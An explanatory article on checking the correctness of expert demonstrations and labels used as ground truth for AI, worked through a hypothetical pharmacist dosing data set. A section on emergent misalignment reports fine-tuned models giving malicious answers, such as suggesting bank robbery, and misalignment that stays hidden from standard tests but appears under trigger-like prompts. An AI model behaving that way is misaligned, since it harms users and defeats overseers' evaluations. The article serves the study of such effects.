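# Quality assurance of expert demonstrations used as ground truth for AI systems

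## Expert demonstrations, expert judgements and what makes them ground truth

Expert demonstrations are recorded examples of skilled people doing a task, such as a doctor's written answer to a question, a mathematician's worked solution, or the movements an operator uses to steer a robot arm. AI developers collect them so that a model can learn the task by imitation. They also collect expert judgements, which are experts' verdicts on a case or on someone else's output, such as a diagnosis from a scan or a score for an essay. Developers treat both kinds of material as correct when they train and test models, and material treated this way is called ground truth. Quality assurance means finding out how much of it is actually correct and fixing or removing the rest.

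Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s. One definition in that field is information measured directly at ground level rather than interpreted from remotely obtained data. Machine learning uses the term more loosely. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, distinguish its general meaning, information that objective evidence shows to be true, from its meaning in AI, the data from which an algorithm learns. Training data can therefore be called ground truth even when it is wrong. For an earlier study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), the same three researchers watched managers at a major US hospital evaluate five machine-learning tools. Every tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in trial use. According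 to *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025), many machine-learning researchers would rather drop the term altogether.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group wants a model that drafts answers to dosing questions from its wards, such as how much of an antibiotic to give a patient with failing kidneys or how fast to lower a steroid dose. It has 12 pharmacists write 2,000 answers as training material. This arrangement is common and is usually called human in the loop, meaning that people supply, correct or approve what an AI system learns or does.

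### What experts supply

Each of the pharmacists' 2,000 answers is a demonstration, which pairs a situation (the question and any patient details) with what the expert did. In robotics, the pairs come in long sequences. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the usual method, teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot with a joystick or keyboard while software records the state and the action at every time step. A scripted controller can also serve as the expert, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) mentions large, well-aligned language models as another source of demonstrations.

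A label is a judgement chosen from a fixed list. If the hospital group showed its pharmacists existing prescriptions and asked them to mark each dose "safe", "too high" or "too low", it would be collecting labels. Labels can train a classifier or serve as the answer key in a test. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALM* that when several people label the same item, most developers take a majority vote or an average before training and discard the record of who chose what.

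Experts can also compare. Shown two draft answers, a pharmacist picks the better one, and many such preferences together train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r. Zeng and colleagues present the standard assumption, which is that the probability of an expert preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

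Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Preferences are also used in testing, to measure the share of comparisons that a model wins. Zeng and colleagues note that preferences usually cost less to obtain than demonstrations, and the standard procedure uses both.

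Finally, experts write down what a good answer would be. A reference answer is the answer on record as correct for one item. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the resulting score as a weighted sum over the criteria. A rubric for a dosing answer might give 5 points for adjusting to kidney function, 3 for stating the dose with its unit and 2 for stating the interval. An answer that met only the last two criteria would earn 5 out of 10. Real rubrics tend to be longer. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that expert-written rubrics average from 7.4 criteria in one test collection to 30.5 in another, with 14.7 in the medical collection HealthBench. Rubric scores can be used to grade a test or as the reward in training. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubrics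 and preferences are the two dominant signals for training beyond imitation in fields where no program can check an answer.

Demonstrations and judgements are not interchangeable. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), imitation can teach a model anything an expert can demonstrate, but not what an expert can only judge. The model copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good.

### The training objective

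A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on example answers, adjusting its parameters to make the tokens the expert wrote more probable. Roboticists call the same method behaviour cloning. In robotics, the situation is the robot's sensor readings, the action is a motor command, and the policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. A language model is also a policy, with tokens as its actions, and Zeng and colleagues write out supervised fine-tuning as a case of behaviour cloning.

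Santana derives the objective from a question: how probable would the experts' recorded actions be if the model had been choosing? If the recorded pairs are independent of each other, the answer is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising:

loss(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Here sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the expert did in it, and θ is the model's parameters. For a written answer, log p is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. For continuous actions such as the angle of a joint, Santana uses the squared distance between the model's action and the expert's. This is the same loss, up to constants, for a policy whose actions follow a normal distribution of fixed width.

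The formula does not depend on whether aᵢ is right. Suppose the right dose for a patient is 250 mg, but the pharmacist writes 500 mg. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "250" a probability of 0.6 and "500" a probability of 0.3, treating each figure as one token. The loss at that token is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. If the pharmacist had written 250 mg, it would have been −ln 0.6, about 0.51. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of "500", at the expense of "250" and all other tokens. The slope of −ln p is −1/p, so its magnitude is 3.3 for "500" and would have been 1.7 for "250". The loss is twice as steep for the wrong dose because the model initially gave it half the probability.

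*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion using reinforcement learning. It rewrites the fine-tuning update as a reinforcement learning update in which the reward is 1 if the output exactly matches the expert's and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability the model assigned to that output. In a related formulation, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) sets the "advantage" of every demonstrated token, its measured benefit over the average alternative, to 1. Under both formulations, the 500 mg answer gets the same 1 that a correct answer would have got. In Wu and colleagues' version, the weight on that 1 depends only on the model's probability for the expert's answer and is larger when the probability is lower, so the wrong figure in the example above gets more weight than the right one would have.

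*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds how far an imitation learner that never observes a reward falls short of the expert. The expert policy is arbitrary and "not assumed to be optimal". Santana, writing for students, says that behaviour cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally. The two statements are compatible, because the bound holds for any expert but is useful only if the expert is good. Zeng and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do. If the pharmacists write a wrong dose for some type of patient one time in twenty, a model that has learned perfectly from them, and that draws its answers in proportion to its probabilities, will also do so one time in twenty.

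Testing has the same gap, since a score against expert labels measures only agreement with the experts. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn, reports 97.1% accuracy for its own labels. A model that scored much higher against those labels would be reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes.

### Kinds of ground truth

The objective cannot ensure that the answers are correct, so their correctness depends on what supports them. The best support is a check that does not rest on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour, tests that a computer program passes, or a proof that proof-checking software accepts. For medical images, *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists histopathology (the examination of tissue under a microscope), follow-up examinations, a different type of scan, and clinical outcomes such as the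 time until a tumour returns. A pathologist still has to interpret the tissue slide, but the slide provides evidence that the scan does not contain.

Even direct measurement involves choices. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if the data set held one image from before the impact and one from after it. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because the data set had no earlier image. An objective outcome can also measure the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues reject court outcomes as a measure of a lawyer's work because a strong brief can lose when the facts of the case are unfavourable.

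Where no independent check exists, developers combine the answers of several experts. In *Fully Automated AI-Based Lymph Node Measurements in Chest CT*, 13 readers measured each lymph node and the median became the ground truth, because routine scans offer no objective standard for a node's diameter. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists each examined every X-ray alone, without seeing the others' verdicts or the AI's, then discussed the cases on which they differed and voted if discussion failed. Such procedures give the view of one panel. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) states that consensus "is not the same as objective truth" and leaves open whether an equally qualified panel would have set different targets. Consensus also loses its value as a test if it includes the answers of the system being tested.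 A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that the study took the median opinion of the radiologists and the AI together as the truth, then scored the AI against it.

Much ground truth is one expert's opinion. The sleep recordings in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) were each scored by a single specialist during routine care, and the paper acknowledges that a model trained on them may reproduce the patterns in that scoring. One person listened to 197 clips to produce the accuracy figure in *TamilEOT*, and three of their judgements turned out to be wrong on a second listening. The pharmacists' answers are also single-expert opinions, unless the hospital group has someone check them.

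One data set often mixes these kinds of support. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, malignant cases required both tissue confirmation and the agreement of two radiologists, while benign cases required only the agreement of the radiologists. A cancer that both radiologists missed and no biopsy caught could therefore be labelled benign. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of eye tumours, handles this better by using histopathology as the primary standard, recording the consensus of three specialists who had not seen the pathology results, and treating agreement with each as a separate outcome.

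### Random error and shared error

How much a consensus is worth depends on the kind of mistake its members make. For a numerical answer such as a dose or a diameter:

recorded answer = true answer + shared error + random error

Random errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, a misread weight or a lapse from tiredness, vary from expert to expert or from day to day and tend to cancel in an average. Averaging does not remove shared errors, which most of the experts make in the same way, for instance because all 12 pharmacists learned from the same outdated dosing table. The lymph-node study includes this caveat about its own median of 13 readers, which reduces the effect of outliers but keeps any bias the readers share.

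A habit peculiar to one expert falls between the two, because its effect depends on whether other experts answer the same questions. If one pharmacist always rounds doses up, averaging her answers with those of the other 11 would largely remove the effect. But if she alone answers 167 of the questions, the model trains on 167 answers biased towards higher doses.

### Six properties to test for

Whether a set of demonstrations deserves to serve as ground truth comes down to six properties.

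| Property | Definition | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The recorded answer is right. | Share of a random sample that survives an independent check or, where none exists, a fresh examination by other experts |
| Consistency | Like cases get like answers, from one expert over time and from different experts. | Blind repeats of the same item; agreement between experts, for instance as kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) |
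| Coverage | The set contains the situations that the system will meet, rare ones included. | Number of demonstrations for each type of case, set against how common and how dangerous that type is in real use |
| Reproducibility from the information the model receives | An expert who sees only the model's input can reach the recorded answer. | Share of answers that a second expert reproduces from that input alone |
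| Independence of errors between experts | One expert's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. | On items with a verified answer, how often two experts are wrong together, set against the product of their separate error rates |
| Traceability | Each item leads back to its author, sources, instructions and later changes. | Share of a random sample whose history someone can reconstruct from the records |

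Consistency is much easier to measure than correctness, and people often report it instead. In *EngTrace* (2025), 15 engineering experts marked solutions step by step and reached a kappa of 0.781 on the steps and 0.966 on the final answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. When they marked some of the solutions again without seeing their first verdicts, the two passes agreed at 0.828. These good figures would be just as high if all 15 experts shared a misconception. Yang and colleagues point out that raters who agree may be converging on surface cues only loosely related to quality. Low consistency also causes problems. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that where expert answers vary a lot, any expert, human or machine, can score deceptively low against the majority answer.

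If two pharmacists are each wrong on 10% of the verified questions and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, their mistakes have a common cause, such as a shared source, a badly worded instruction, or questions that are hard for everyone. Keeping experts from seeing each other's answers, as the dental study did, prevents copying but not the mistakes they share because they learned the same things at university.

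Coverage matters because a model learns little about situations that the experts never recorded. Santana describes how a robot that strays from the demonstrated path enters states that are rare or absent in its training data, where its policy is least reliable. The hospital group would have a similar problem if only three of its 2,000 excellent answers were about newborns.

A correct answer can still fail on reproducibility if the expert used information that the model does not receive. The radiologists in the mammography study had the patients' records, their earlier mammograms, and biopsies from the 12 months after each image. This information improves the labels, but a model given only the image would be trained towards conclusions that the image may not support. The same problem arises when a pharmacist telephones the ward to ask for a patient's weight, then writes the right dose without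 mentioning the call. The training example then gives a confident dose in answer to a question that does not include the weight.

People tend to discover poor traceability late, when they reuse the data. A widely used benchmark classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. It labels mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is a sensible precaution, but does not record which ones they were. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many papers would have reached different conclusions with the original three classes.

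## How experts' errors become the model's errors

Suppose each of the 12 pharmacists gets one dose in ten wrong. A model trained on their 2,000 answers might have a lower or higher error rate, depending on whether the pharmacists make the same mistakes and how the model picks its answers. Experiments since 2025 suggest that training on wrong answers about one subject can also change how a model behaves on others.

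### Random errors can cancel

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model that only imitates experts can outperform all of them. In their setting, k experts face the same questions, and one expert picked at random answers each question. If fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, the training data follow the average of the experts:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

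A model that has learned perfectly from unlimited data therefore equals f̄. Suppose each answer has a score, such as 1 for a right dose and 0 for a wrong one. If the model draws its answers in proportion to its probabilities, its expected score is the mean of the experts' scores. A mean cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the best expert does at least as well as the model.

Developers can, however, change how the model draws its answers through a setting called temperature (τ). The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the model give its most likely answer almost every time. If the model assigns 0.6 to the right dose and 0.4 to a wrong one, it gives the right dose 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

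Zhang and colleagues show that sampling a model at a low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. In a hypothetical example with three pharmacists and three groups of patients, each pharmacist is always wrong about a different group and always right about the other two. On a test with equal numbers from each group, every pharmacist scores 67%, and so does a model trained on their answers and sampled at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, the model scores 100%, because two of the three pharmacists are right about every group.

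The paper proves that a model can beat the best expert at some low temperature if and only if it would do so by always giving its most likely answer. This condition holds for a group of experts who each know one part of the subject and guess elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of those parts. It also holds for a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks an answer at random, because the model can leave out the random errors.

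In the hospital group's data, each question has only one answer, so an error can be outweighed only by correct answers to similar questions. If 30 answers concern the same antibiotic in patients with failing kidneys and two of them contain errors, the model should still give the right dose the highest probability. If a question is unlike any other in the set, no other answers can outweigh an error in its answer. A model that trains repeatedly on a small set can also memorise individual answers, including the wrong ones. The theory leaves this out because it assumes unlimited data.

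To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models on transcripts of human chess games from Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models received the moves and the result of each game, but no rules, no picture of the board and no evaluation of the moves. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to obtain a rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They lost this advantage at high temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

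Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and keeps the sensible moves. Nearly every position after about move 15 is unique, so the models must have pooled moves from similar positions, as the dosing model would have to pool similar questions.

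The failure at 1500 probably has to do with the diversity of the players' moves. The researchers measured how evenly moves were spread over the legal options in common positions, and found less spread in the data sets with higher rating caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. This explanation is based on only three models, and the measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The researchers also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

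Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this cancelling of errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways an imitator can outperform its experts. Their simulated experts each knew some facts about a fictional world and held false beliefs about the rest. In the denoising experiment, a model imitating 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. This worked because the simulation chose each false belief at random, so the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives and the right answer was the most common. Wrong doses are less likely to be spread out, since common slips such as doubling a dose or misplacing a decimal point lead to the same few figures.

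"Skill selection" depends on experts writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a kidney specialist is right on 95% of kidney questions and 70% of questions about newborns, and the reverse is true of a newborn specialist. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 82.5%. If the hospital group assigns questions at random, a model trained on their answers and sampled at temperature 1 also scores 82.5%. If each specialist instead writes 90% of the answers in her own subject, the model's score rises to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. The best expert's score no longer limits the model's, because that limit depends on questions being assigned at random.

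Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that an imitator can beat both in this way only if the expert who is better at a question is, on the whole, also more likely to answer it. In their simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. The hospital group could therefore improve its data, even before anyone checks an answer, by sending each question to the pharmacist who knows most about it.

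"Skill generalization" means combining facts that no single expert holds together. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows that town's mayor, a model trained on both might name the mayor of the person's birthplace. The model in this experiment answered 34% of such questions, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A method that exploited simple word associations answered 20%. This evidence is weaker than for the other two, and all of these figures come from experts whose knowledge and errors the researchers designed.

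### Shared errors do not cancel

A vote helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Take five experts who judge whether a dose is safe, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

If five experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. Suppose a guideline change affects 10% of the questions, and 80% of experts still follow the old rule on them. Each expert then has only a 20% chance of being right on those questions, and the majority is right 5.8% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 94.2% + 0.1 × 5.8%, or about 85%.

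Hiring more experts cannot raise the majority's overall accuracy above 90%. If the majority's accuracy is m on the unaffected 90% of questions, it is 1 − m on the affected 10%. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m, which is at most 0.9 because m cannot exceed 1.

| Experts voting | Accuracy on unaffected questions | Accuracy on affected questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
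| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 85.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 89.1% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 0.04% | 89.97% |

When only one in five experts follows the current rule on a question, taking a majority vote among more experts makes the result worse. A single expert picked at random follows the current rule 20% of the time, while a majority of 25 almost never does. A model trained on many such experts behaves the same way. It gives the current rule 20% of the time at temperature 1 and never near temperature 0, because lowering the temperature removes the correct minority answer along with random slips.

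Agreement between the experts doesn't help detect the errors either, since 80% of them agree on both kinds of question. The hospital group would have to compare the answers with a source outside the panel, such as the current edition of the guideline. In tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot, copied errors can also build up.

Shared errors can also come from the instruments that experts use. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint breaks down, by applying the Kellgren–Lawrence scale to X-rays. Its developers worked decades ago with a white British population, so the scale may miss causes of pain that are more common in other groups. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study that compared these grades with patients' own reports of pain.

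The study covered 4,172 people in the United States who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. On a standard questionnaire, Black patients reported pain that averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. When the researchers compared patients with the same grade, the gap fell only to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of the disparity. The gap should have shrunk much more if the grades captured its physical causes.

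The researchers then trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict each patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Among patients with the same predicted score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the disparity. The X-rays therefore held information about Black patients' pain that the grades left out. A model trained to reproduce the grades would have had no training signal for that information, and a larger panel of radiologists using the same scale would not have supplied one.

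The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of ground truth. With no Black patients in the training data, the network's predictions accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included Black patients. Replacing the grade with the network's score could also affect treatment. In a simulation of who would qualify for knee surgery, doing so raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

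Patients' pain reports are also imperfect ground truth, because stress, physical work and other factors outside the knee affect pain. Grote and Keeling point out that the researchers offered no causal explanation for their view that the disparity originates in the knee. They also discuss the possibility that the network is less accurate for white patients, but call this speculative. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. The study is good evidence that the grades leave something out, but it does not identify what.

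### Wrong answers can change unrelated behaviour

A model trained on wrong doses gives wrong doses because it copies them, but copying does not explain every effect of flawed training data. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes in 2025, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

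Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer, then asked each copy 44 questions designed to bring out harmful behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

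Training on each set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy of the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for quality assurance because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

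To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to passages in which morally dubious characters speak. It became more active in all the misaligned models. The researchers made the original GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening this feature, and they reduced misalignment in misaligned models by weakening it.

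Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about one subject can make it behave badly on others. One proposed explanation is that the model learned to imitate many sorts of character from its original training text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards anything that makes bad advice more probable, including strengthening a malicious character, and such a character also behaves badly in other ways.

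### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code examples were insecure. In both subjects, the activity of the toxic persona feature rose substantially at 5% wrong data, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. The researchers do not regard 25% as a safe limit, because attackers in earlier experiments had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

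It is unclear why health advice and code differ so much. Wang and colleagues attribute code's weaker effect partly to differences in how they produced the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) points to the format. In its experiments, switching training examples between formats, such as a request for advice and a coding task, could greatly change how much misalignment resulted, even when the content stayed the same. If format matters that much, the pharmacists' question-and-answer data resemble OpenAI's health advice data, the more sensitive of its two cases.

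The threshold also depends on the other data mixed with the wrong answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six models were trained on equal parts of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues trained models on OpenAI's wrong answers alone. A random 5% of the set, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as all 5,900. OpenAI's mixture with 5% wrong answers contained about the same number, 300, but the model trained on it passed the behavioural tests. The two experiments used different models and subjects, but they suggest that the share of wrong answers matters more than their number.

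Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each example of wrong career advice contributed to misalignment, then removed 20% of the examples and trained again. Training on the full set produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the examples with the highest estimates lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing those with the lowest estimates raised it to almost 55%. Removing 20% at random made almost no difference. The most influential examples differed from model to model, so a list of the worst answers for one model would be only a rough guide for another. The overall error rate therefore cannot predict how much misalignment the errors will cause, even for a known model and subject.

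*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) addresses the common question of how much bad data a developer can use without harming a model, but its answer is unusable because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades a model's performance in the subject the data covers, while the results section calls the effect of the same amounts "insignificant". Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the abstract's conclusion.

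Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model further on 120 samples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that later training on ordinary data can leave behind some of the misalignment caused by bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 samples of ordinary helpful chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard tests. When they told it to write its answers in a format resembling the insecure code, the rate was ten times higher, but still only 0.41%, so the second round of training had removed most of the misalignment even in that format.

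Mixing good and bad data from the start concealed much more misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary chat in various proportions. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. In the code-like format, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5%. OpenAI's thresholds therefore describe how much bad data makes a model fail a particular test, and a model can fail a different test with much less.

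Another experiment shows how this could happen within one subject. The researchers built a set of recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this set gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. If the pharmacists' errors were concentrated in answers about newborns, for example, it would make sense to check for side effects by asking the model about newborns.

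### Ordinary human errors

In all of these experiments, researchers produced the wrong answers on purpose, usually by asking a language model for them. An expert's honest mistakes differ from these in frequency and kind. A pharmacist who misreads a weight still writes the rest of the answer carefully, and most of her other answers are right.

Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, including 6,000 functions with security holes from public software and 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. For comparison, they used secure functions and good answers. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent, with answers that were often rambling or garbled. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every data set. The toxic persona feature was not very active,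 and the flawed sets had only slightly and inconsistently worse effects than the good ones.

The incoherence may arise because the human text differs in style from what the model would have written. When GPT-4o minimally reworded some of the human answers, training on the new versions caused less incoherence and less misalignment. The starting model also mattered. An OpenAI version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers to 7% of the questions, and fine-tuning it on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate.

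In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring result with open Qwen models. They collected the highest-voted and lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more. If well-regarded answers also had this effect, errors cannot be the only cause. The tone of the site or the difference between human writing and the model's own style might contribute, as OpenAI's rewriting experiment suggests.

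For a set like the pharmacists', the evidence suggests that wrong doses are the main danger. Nobody has shown that a modest share of honest mistakes by careful experts makes a model malicious, and OpenAI found almost no such effect in a safety-trained model in its tests with human data. But those tests did not use prompts that resembled the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment with such prompts. Wang and colleagues themselves say that they cannot rule the effect out. Fixing the wrong answers reduces both risks. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found that replacing bad medical advice with corrected answers reduced misalignment more than deleting it did.

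Reading a data set before training does not reliably show whether it will have side effects. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked AI models to predict whether fine-tuning on a given data set would increase a given kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery. On a balanced test where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A more structured method scored 69.7%. It used an AI auditor to search the data set for patterns that push a model towards misbehaviour, then combined the auditor's ratings with how often each kind of behaviour had emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it. This method was still wrong about three times in ten, and the study measured behaviour through multiple-choice answers, which may differ from what a model does in conversation. The hospital group would still have to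 test the trained model on questions outside dosing, including some in the same format as the pharmacists' answers.

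## Choosing and testing the experts

The hospital group can keep many wrong answers out of its data by choosing pharmacists who rarely make mistakes. To do this, it needs a way to identify those pharmacists. The task must also be one that people can learn to do accurately, because on some tasks even highly qualified experts do no better than novices.

### Tasks that allow expertise

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of professionals such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably point to the right answer, and the expert must have had prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback.

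Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were using a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Long-range politics is not regular enough for experts to learn to predict it. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's 15-year study, in which experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. More practice would not help, and a model trained on such forecasts would learn little beyond the experts' opinions.

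Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. His review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The table applies some of the features he thought separated the two groups.

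| Feature that favours expertise | Dosing by kidney function | Long-range political forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable outcomes | Kidney function largely determines how fast the body clears many drugs | Small accidents can change the course of events |
| Repetition | A ward pharmacist sees similar cases every week | Each situation is largely new |
| Feedback | For some drugs, a blood test shows the level within days | Results arrive years later and are open to dispute |
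| Judging things, not behaviour | The pharmacist judges a physical process | The forecaster judges what people will do |
| Decision aids | Formulas and dosing tables exist | Few exist |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Likewise, a pharmacist who sees blood levels for one antibiotic every day may never learn what happened to patients whose steroid dose she lowered, because any problems appear after they go home. The hospital group should therefore test pharmacists on these two tasks separately.

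Some parts of the job don't need an expert. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* proposes that experts' advantage over novices is greatest on moderately structured problems and smallest on those with very little or very high structure. Kahneman and Klein point out that in highly predictable environments people do worse than algorithms because their attention lapses. Software should therefore calculate a kidney-adjusted dose, while pharmacists decide whether the formula suits the patient.

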